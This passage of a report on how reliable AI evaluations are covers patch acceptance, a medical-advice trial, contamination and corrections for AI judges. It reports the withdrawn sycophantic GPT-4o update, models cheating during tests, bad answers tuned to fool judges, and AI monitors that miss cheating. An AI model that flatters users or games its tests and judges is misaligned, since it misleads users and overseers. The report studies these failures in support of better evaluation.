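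Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

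The 68% figure is based on only 47 patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. That uncertainty could change the 24-point gap by five to seven points but wouldn't come close to closing it. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and a check mostly supported this. Maintainers reviewed a sample of failed patches covering 27 tasks and found an acceptable patch for only one task. The assumption needed checking because OpenAI had just abandoned the benchmark over contamination and tests that reject correct code.

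Some of the rejected patches were badly written, while others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost tied on the tests, with 61 and 63 passes, but the maintainers objected to the quality of GPT-5's code much more often, a difference that a team comparing only the scores would have missed.

The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's objections and revise the patch. METR thinks better instructions could have prevented many of the rejections, so it doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

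In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how long experienced open-source programmers took to complete their tasks with and without AI. They took longer with it, although leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that the patch results make this slightly less surprising. Code that works but isn't ready to use still has to be read and fixed, which may take more time than the AI saved.

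### Medical advice for the public

When a member of the public asks a chatbot for medical advice, the outcome depends on what the model knows, what the person tells it and how they interpret the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read doctors' descriptions of medical problems, then had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

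The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the same descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
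| Control group | About 47% | About the same as people using the models |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. The models' responses included a relevant condition in roughly 70% of the conversations. Part of the loss in accuracy came from participants who left out important symptoms, and the rest came from participants who didn't pick the right suggestion out of several. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

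Bean and colleagues also had another model play the patient, which would be a cheaper way to catch such problems. The simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their results also varied less than people's and were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. A simulated patient probably describes its symptoms more completely and uses the advice more reliably than a worried person does. OpenAI now uses simulated users in its mental health tests, which may have the same weakness unless someone has compared the simulations with real conversations.

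The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might answer a chatbot's questions more carefully than someone who has only read about a headache. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing information. These are good reasons not to apply the 34.5% figure to a current chatbot. But a higher score on medical exam questions wouldn't show that the problem had gone away, because the old models already had enough medical knowledge to name the condition.

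### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, through automated tests, expert testing and an experiment with real users, but had to withdraw it within days. The model had become sycophantic, flattering people and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

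OpenAI's automated tests of the update covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

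The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic by weakening the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

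The A/B test also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model. OpenAI was therefore checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback that had helped spoil it. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it in the experiment. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this error, much as adding AI judges doesn't help when they all share a bias. Human feedback was part of the failure, so it can't be explained only by automated tests failing to detect what people would have noticed.

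In the two accounts, OpenAI announced that it would:

- treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and users like the model
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models before release
- improve its automated tests and user experiments, including tests of whether models follow its published rules for their behavior
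- change its training methods and instructions to discourage sycophancy, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction
- give users more control over ChatGPT's personality
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise is probably the hardest to keep, since it could mean holding back a popular product over a few employees' bad feeling about it. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened with most updates, ignoring the testers this time was a more understandable mistake than it looks in hindsight. The company also published no scores from the tests, so outsiders can't check its claim that the results were good.

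### Results that bore the scores out

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to nearly 98% in September 2026. Contamination or practice on similar problems might explain much of a rise like this, but neither can explain a proof that nobody had found before. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

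Lean is a much better automated grader than most, because a proof can't pass by sounding convincing and people need to check little more than whether the formal statement matches the conjecture. So one of the best confirmations of automated scores itself comes from automated evaluation, in a field where the grader measures almost exactly what people care about. The proofs don't show how often the models succeed, though, because the companies chose which results to announce and the public doesn't know how many other problems the models failed to solve.

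Forecasting tests a model on events that haven't happened yet, so the model can't have memorized the answers and nobody can tune it to them. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP (2026) reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that no AI had won it before.

Another Metaculus comparison, on questions from May to August 2026, ended in a statistical tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. The contests include only questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, which leaves out much of the judgment that people want from a forecaster. The results are still strong evidence that models have improved at something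 useful outside the benchmarks.

### Work without an answer key

METR has tried to measure progress both on tasks a machine can check and on tasks it can't. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At a 50% success rate, the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

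Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that when models had to design a new test of AI, METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason for caution about AI judges on questions without a reference answer.

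The same article reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. It doesn't explain how this fits with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. Such ratings depend on a few experts' opinions, so they can't provide a trend as precise as the one for software tasks. Even for software tasks, cheating made METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable.

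OpenAI has compared its models with the work of its own researchers. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. It cautions that overall research probably won't speed up as much as these measures improve, because research has many other bottlenecks. A November post with the same main title examines where the agents perform unevenly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives some of the post's figures. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

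OpenAI also found that its models did worse on work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to calculate how much worse by converting models' results on a range of benchmarks into estimated time horizons, at the stricter standard of 80% success, and comparing them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

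Naam's result points in the same direction as OpenAI's own finding, but the size of the gap is much less certain. One criticism Naam discusses is that some real tasks may be impossible. Suppose that 15% of employees' requests are impossible because essential information is missing. An agent that completes 90% of the others succeeds only 76.5% of the time overall. If that is true even of short tasks, the agent has no 80% time horizon, although it does most of the feasible work. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, so part of the gap could come from this difference in tasks rather than from weakness in the agents. A fair comparison would have skilled people attempt a sample of the same office tasks under the same conditions.

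### A sound trend with the wrong level

A score can be wrong about how good a model is and right about how fast models are improving. Suppose that time horizons in real work grow as

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the starting horizon, t is time and D is the doubling time. If a benchmark always overstates the real horizon by a factor of c, it reports c × H(t). Every reported horizon is then wrong, but the doubling time is still D. With D at four months and c at 10, for example, a model that the benchmark puts at 20 hours can really manage only two. The benchmark would still be right that models should reach four hours in another four months.

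METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people. These times vary from person to person, and on some tasks, everyone who tried failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR recruited better programmers for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would seem shorter than they should, and the error would grow as models improved, which could distort the trend as well.

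A doubling of an AI model's time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside charts that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

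The patch study roughly tests whether the gap between scores and usefulness changes over time. Across its five models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Data on five models from a single period can't show whether usefulness is falling further behind the scores.

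Even if the trend holds on average, it may not hold for a particular product. Suppose one team spends 90% of its time checking training runs and 10% on the complex coding that OpenAI's agents found hard, while another team does the reverse. An agent that succeeds at 79% of the checks and 25% of the coding tasks would succeed at about 74% of the first team's tasks and 30% of the second's. If the next model gains ten points on both kinds of task, the benchmark score would correctly show progress, but the agent would still fail at most of the second team's tasks. A company can avoid misreading the score by testing the model on a sample of its own work, and it can often automate much of that testing.

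The benchmark may measure an ability that no longer limits the results of some groups of users. On their own, the models in the medical study named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so knowing more medicine could add at most five percentage points. People using the models scored about 60 points lower. They might benefit much more from a model that asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation, but a medical exam doesn't test either.

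A risk can grow while scores improve. The updated GPT-4o did well on the qualities OpenAI measured but became more sycophantic. Averaging in more mathematics or coding tests would have made the problem even harder to see. OpenAI needed to decide before the release to measure sycophancy separately and set a limit for it.

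## Trials of technical safeguards

A separate test for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but a new test can also be undermined by contamination, cheating and grading errors. Researchers have tried safeguards against each problem, usually one at a time and on a small scale.

### New and hidden questions

Evaluators can prevent contamination by using questions that no model has seen. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested how much this matters in a controlled experiment with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task left out one value and offered four candidates for it. Nothing in the task showed which was right, so a model could only guess unless it had learned the answer in training. Singh trained two versions of each model and gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the answer and the other hadn't.

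Model versions that hadn't seen an answer picked it about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Having seen it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the task hardly reduced this gain, and restructuring its data or commands still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. Evaluators therefore can't make an old test fresh just by rewording it. The size of the effect is harder to generalize, because the experiment covered only two open models, the training repeated each answer 64 times, and remembering an arbitrary value is not much like remembering a worked solution.

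Evidence from real benchmarks is less controlled. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions and estimated that it raised scores by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 attempted contest problems published after its training data ended. GPT-4's performance showed a "cliff like decline" on the medium and hard problems. Memorization would explain this, but the new problems may also have been harder, as Recht and colleagues concluded about their new photographs.

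A cleaner trial would take one pool of questions, publish a random half and later test new models on both halves. The halves would be equally difficult on average, so a lower score on the unpublished half would reveal the effect of publication. With 500 questions in each half and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 2.5 points, which is enough to detect a ten-point drop but not a three-point one. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find.

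Hiding a test's questions may not keep it useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found 29 saturated. Benchmarks with private questions fared no better than public ones, but only four were private, so this is weak evidence. Benchmarks curated by experts held up better, though differences in age may explain part of that, since older benchmarks are more often saturated. A hidden test will also saturate if models really learn what it measures.

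Evaluators who rotate their questions need to know when to replace them. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index offers one rule. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, and an index near 1 means that the leading models are indistinguishable. Scores of 95% and 93% on a test of 10,000 questions give an index of 0.70, which counts as high, even though by ordinary statistics the two-point gap is about six standard errors and clearly real. The index is high because it treats 10,000 questions as if there were only 100, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. A high index is therefore a better reason to examine a benchmark than to retire it.

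Rotation also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If an unchanged model scores 70% on the old questions and 64% on the new ones, the new questions are probably harder, or the model had seen some of the old ones. Evaluators can measure the shift by running several old models on each new set, if the developers still offer those models.

Limiting submissions, or reporting only clear improvements as the Ladder algorithm does, reduces what competitors can learn about hidden questions from their scores. Neither method helps when an evaluator has to send the questions to a developer's own servers, because the evaluator then has only the developer's promise that they won't be used to train the next model.

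The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the test. CAISI points out that public transcripts of SWE-bench runs let people work out how much models had gained from solutions left in the projects' histories. When a test is hidden, its owner has to find such faults. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private, but a subset can easily miss faults in individual tasks. If 5% of tasks have a certain fault, ten published samples, the number MKA offers, have only a 40% chance of including one. A fault in the shared grading code would be much easier to spot.

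### Correcting a judge with human labels

An AI judge's pass rate is misleading if the judge wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails, or the reverse. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers. People grade a sample and find that the judge passes 95% of the good answers (its sensitivity, q₁) but fails only 50% of the bad ones (its specificity, q₀). If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate is

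p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 67%

If 200 of 300 answers are good, and the judge passes 190 of the good ones and 50 of the 100 bad ones, it passes 240 answers, or 80% of the total.

Epidemiologists have used the same formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In the example, the correction divides by 0.45, which more than doubles any error in the numerator. If people label 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure the error rates, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 57% to 76%, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

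Ignoring the judge and grading 200 random answers by hand would give a narrower interval, from about 60% to 73%. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they tried seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena. The correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate close competitors. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected score to be more precise than human grading with the same number of labels. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

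Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more efficiently. The judge grades a large number of answers, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator adjusts the judge's average by the average difference between people and judge:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers overall, but in a sample of 200 it passes 81% while people pass 68%, the estimate subtracts the 13-point gap and becomes 80 − 13 = 67%. A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight if they track the human labels poorly, so with a useless judge the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In this example, the best weighting narrows the margin of error from 6.5 points with human labels alone to about 5.5.

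That is a modest gain for 10,000 extra grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method using random samples of pass-or-fail grades can do much better. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones, the judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is 0.28, so 200 human labels used with the judge are worth at most about 280 without it. Dorner and colleagues also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge grades answers correctly no more often than the tested model answers questions correctly. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it grades.

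This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. Suppose a judge model answers 84% of questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. A model that makes the same mistakes as the judge scores 100%, while a perfect model scores 84%. Among models that also answer that 84% correctly, the scores can rank the more accurate ones lower.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings were usually smaller than the theoretical limit of two. The multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B or, with finer-grained scores from the judge, when Llama 3.1 405B judged a smaller model from its own family. This limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a program checks formal proofs. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes eight.

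### Using what is known about the judge

A small set of human labels can also produce an implausible estimate of the judge's accuracy. If people label only five bad answers and the judge passes all of them, the estimated share of bad answers it catches is zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a constrained-likelihood method. The method estimates three numbers together: the model's failure rate, the share of failures the judge catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags. It chooses the combination that best fits all the grades while keeping the judge's two rates within a plausible range derived from the human labels.

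For example, if the judge catches 32 of 40 known failures, the method limits its estimate of the judge's true catch rate to between about 71% and 86%. This range narrows as people label more answers.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly the effect of adding 10% more human labels. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to adding 43% more labels. Gains were largest when labels were scarce. In the test on unsafe replies, the 70-billion-parameter judge was ten times the size of the model it judged, so the results may not hold when a weaker judge evaluates a leading model.

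If the true rates lie outside the allowed range, the estimate will be biased, and more grades from the judge won't fix it. When failures are rare, as in most safety tests, a wrong range for false alarms causes the most error. So evaluators should have people label plenty of good answers too, rather than spend the whole budget on suspected failures.

### When the correction stops working

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can make comparisons between models less accurate. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the small model Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B. An AI judge put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points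 behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen, and the shared correction magnified the resulting error.

With separate human labels for each model, prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends checking how well the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones for each model before trusting a comparison. This check gave a clear warning in biology but looked fairly reassuring in mathematics, where the shared correction still reported a gap of up to 9 points between two practically tied models.

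A correction can also go out of date when the tested model adapts to the judge. Suppose the next version of the model in the 80% example gives no more good answers than before, but its bad answers sound more convincing, so the judge fails only 30% of them instead of 50%. The pass rate rises from 80% to 87%, although the true rate is still 67%. The old correction now puts the true rate at 81%, a false gain about twice as large as the one in the uncorrected pass rate.

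*A Coin Flip for Safety* followed attacks on safety training as they progressed and found no clear increase in how harmful people rated the replies. The study suggests that the attacks, which were optimized against a judge, may have been exploiting its quirks. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so this doesn't show a model steadily learning to fool its judge.

Evaluators can catch an outdated correction by having people label a small sample from each new version. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena and five model configurations, one of which was deliberately unhelpful. A correction based on one configuration worked for three others but overestimated the average score of the unhelpful one by 0.31, which the check detected. Evaluators can then recalculate the correction with new labels or decline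 to publish a score.

With reference labels for only 5% of answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly and cost about a fourteenth as much as labeling everything. But GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the trial shows that a cheap judge can imitate an expensive one without testing whether either agrees with people. The unhelpful configuration was also an easy case, since a model that had learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge might have gotten them from GPT-5 too.

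Other studies have the same weakness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored 15 of the 54 collections of code used to check the judge, and a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39. The study calls this "a real weakness", and it means the reported agreement is mostly between two models.

Evaluators can also use human labels to improve the judge itself. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that adding 20 human-graded examples to a judge's instructions raised its agreement with people on ten other examples from 0.80 to 0.86. The judge still scored completeness too low, although disagreements fell from seven to five. Ten examples are too few to show how much the judge improved, and even a better judge still needs correction.

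### Reading transcripts with AI reviewers

Corrections adjust an average, but they don't identify which passes came from cheating. That requires reading the transcripts. CAISI built a tool that gives each transcript to three AI reviewers, along with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. For each suspected case, a reviewer reports its confidence from 1 to 10, its reasons and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can find them quickly. CAISI reports cases where the reviewers' average confidence is at least 5.

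CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then checked the flagged cases and refined the rules to remove false alarms. Starting this way makes the reviewers less likely to miss a whole type of cheating. When the reviewers disagreed, the rules were often unclear. On hacking tasks, the reviewers had mistaken unusual but legitimate solutions for cheating, and they became much more reliable once they could see the intended solution.

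The reviews also led CAISI to change its tests. It now runs coding tests offline and limits hacking tests to approved websites and software downloads. It had previously told models not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, although human experts would normally download the program's source code. The new rule allows this and forbids only looking up details of the flaw itself. The clearer rules helped the models and also reduced false alarms from the tool that checks them.

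CAISI's procedure only partly removes the limits of using AI to check AI. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's random errors, but it can also hide a correct finding. If one reviewer gives a subtle cheat a 10, indicating certainty, and the other two each give it a 2, the average is 4.7, which is too low to be reported. All three reviewers can also miss the same things, as AI judges do. The monitors in ImpossibleBench missed much of the cheating on large programs.

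People who check only the transcripts that reviewers flagged learn how many flags are false, but not how many cheats the reviewers missed. To estimate that, they also need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they find no cheating in 300 of them, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of unflagged transcripts. At half an hour per transcript, that would take 150 hours. Planting known cheats takes less time, but it tests the reviewers only on cheats that somebody has already thought of.

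### Several measures, error bars and old failures

Reporting an error bar is one of the easiest safeguards, but the bar has to account for the judge's mistakes as well as sampling error. If a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, the usual calculation gives a margin of 0.8 points, but the true rate in the example above is 67%, far outside that margin. In Landesberg and Narayan's trial, intervals calculated this way contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Fiedler recommends stating which sources of error an interval includes and publishing the judge's error rates next to the score.

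Using several measures can expose a problem that a single measure would hide, provided they don't all depend on the same judge. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how websites try to get AI search tools to cite them, recommends using at least one measure that needs no judge, such as clicks. If the judge's scores rose while clicks stayed flat, that would be a reason to look more closely.

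Evaluators can also combine measures into one score. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates AI-judge criteria for a task, adds existing automated measures and weights them all to match fewer than 100 human ratings. On product descriptions, the combined score's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a single judge using the same model. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.38 means the score orders about 69% of pairs the same way human ratings do. With a weaker judge model, the combined score for travel plans had no useful relation to human ratings. Combining measures can help, but on these tasks it didn't produce a score that could replace human raters.

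Developers also build tests from failures they have already seen, as OpenAI did with conversations that earlier models had handled badly. These tests show whether an old problem has returned, but they can exaggerate progress because some of the original failures may have happened by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts. If a developer collects the 100 or so prompts it failed and runs the same model on them again, it will pass about 90. The developer can avoid mistaking this for progress by rerunning the old version several times on the new test before comparing it with the next version. Even then, the test covers only problems that somebody has already noticed.

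### Cheap tests for every version, experts for some

Few organizations could run an expert study for every version of a model. *EuroExec* (2026), a business-decision test that relied on human experts, explains that adding new models gets harder over time because the organization loses access to the original experts. A different group of experts would also give somewhat different scores.

Tiered testing handles this by running automated tests on every version and saving expert studies for large changes and odd results. OpenAI's framework already has two tiers, but its advisory group decides case by case whether to ask for a deep dive. Written triggers would make it harder to skip the expert study when a release is urgent. Reasonable triggers would be:

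- The developer has changed the training method or given the model a major new ability.
- A score changes by more than the variation between runs can explain, or rises while related scores stay flat.
- A safety score is so close to its threshold that the error bar includes both sides.
- A small sample of human labels shows that the judge's error rates have changed.
- Transcript reviewers find a new kind of cheating or disagree about many cases.
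- The main benchmark for a risk is saturated.
- Human testers notice a problem that no test measures.
- A random draw selects the version.

The random draw is meant to catch faulty tests that set off none of the other triggers. If a company draws one version in five, there is about an 11% chance that such a test will be used on ten versions without an expert study.

More triggers mean more false alarms. If five triggers use independent statistical tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, about 23% of unchanged versions will set off at least one. A company could first collect a few hundred extra human labels and start a full study only if these confirm the problem.

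These rules could save a lot of expert time. Suppose a company tests 50 versions a year and each expert judgment takes an hour. Studying every version on the scale of GDPval would take 99,000 hours. Labeling 200 answers from every version and fully studying only five versions would take about 19,900 hours. The GPT-4o update would probably have triggered a full study, because expert testers had said the model felt off.

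Landesberg and Narayan's check comes closest to a trial of such a trigger, but it tested only whether a correction still held. A fuller trial would apply a written set of triggers to past releases, including some that later caused problems, and count how many bad releases the triggers would have caught and how many expert studies they would have required.

In the table below, "yes" means an experiment or a comparison with human judgments supports using the safeguard against that failure. "Partly" means the support is mixed or comes from an easy case, and "argued" means the only support is reasoning or calculation. A dash means there is little reason to expect the safeguard to help.

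| Failure | New or hidden tests | Human labels for the judge | Transcript review | Several measures and error bars | Expert study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has memorized the questions | Yes, but not if they are only reworded | – | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| The developer publishes only its luckiest score | Argued | – | – | Argued | – |
| The judge makes the same errors with every model | – | Yes | – | Argued | Argued |
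| The judge's errors differ between models | – | Partly, with labels for each model | – | Argued | Argued |
| The model has adapted to the judge | – | Partly, with new labels | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| The model cheats during the test | Yes, but honest scores also fall | – | Partly | Argued | Argued |
| The score leaves out something users need | – | – | – | Partly | Yes |
| Nobody has thought of the problem yet | – | – | Argued | – | Argued |

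## Reporting rules and outside audits

A developer that uses test scores to sell its models has little reason to pay for a safeguard that might lower those scores. Disclosure rules and outside audits can change this by making a misleading score easier to spot and riskier to publish.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at first that OpenAI was puzzled. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that one setting preserved the model's earlier reasoning and the other condensed its long history. With OpenAI's own setup, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

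The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has since tested OpenAI's newer models with both its standard setup and a "provider adapter", which tailors the test to one company's models. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
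| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The newer model gained 7.6 points on the standard setup but only 0.1 on the adapted one, where scores were already near the maximum. Comparing the older model's standard score with the newer model's adapted score would show a gain of 37 points, most of it due to the setup. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI's September announcement highlighted the higher score.

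The setup can also change which company leads. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. That score is well below the 100% Astra reached with an adapted setup, although Fable might also do better with a setup adapted to it.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the case in its headline, since no setup can solve the puzzles without a capable model. Customers who turn on the same settings may well get the better performance. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies, and the adapted score for predicting what one company's product can do. A developer that doesn't want to mislead has no reason not to publish both scores and name the setup used for each.

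### An audit trail for every score

Naming the setup wouldn't have exposed the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra therefore proposes that nobody publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, which would contain:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any details that the tests require but the tasks don't mention
- what the testers did to limit leaks of the answers
- how much uncertainty remains
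- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

The second score would probably help buyers most. OpenAI and Anthropic already admit in footnotes to their launch posts that models may have memorized some coding tasks, but the footnotes don't estimate how many points this added. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the coding problems most similar to their training data and the least similar. Familiar problems may also be easier, so the gap isn't a clean measure of memorization, but it would still be a useful warning for buyers whose own code is unlike anything on the internet.

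Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or testing any rival model. Disclosing a private test in full would ruin it, because the answers would soon reach the training data. A company could instead let an outside reviewer inspect the tasks in confidence and publish the number of faults.

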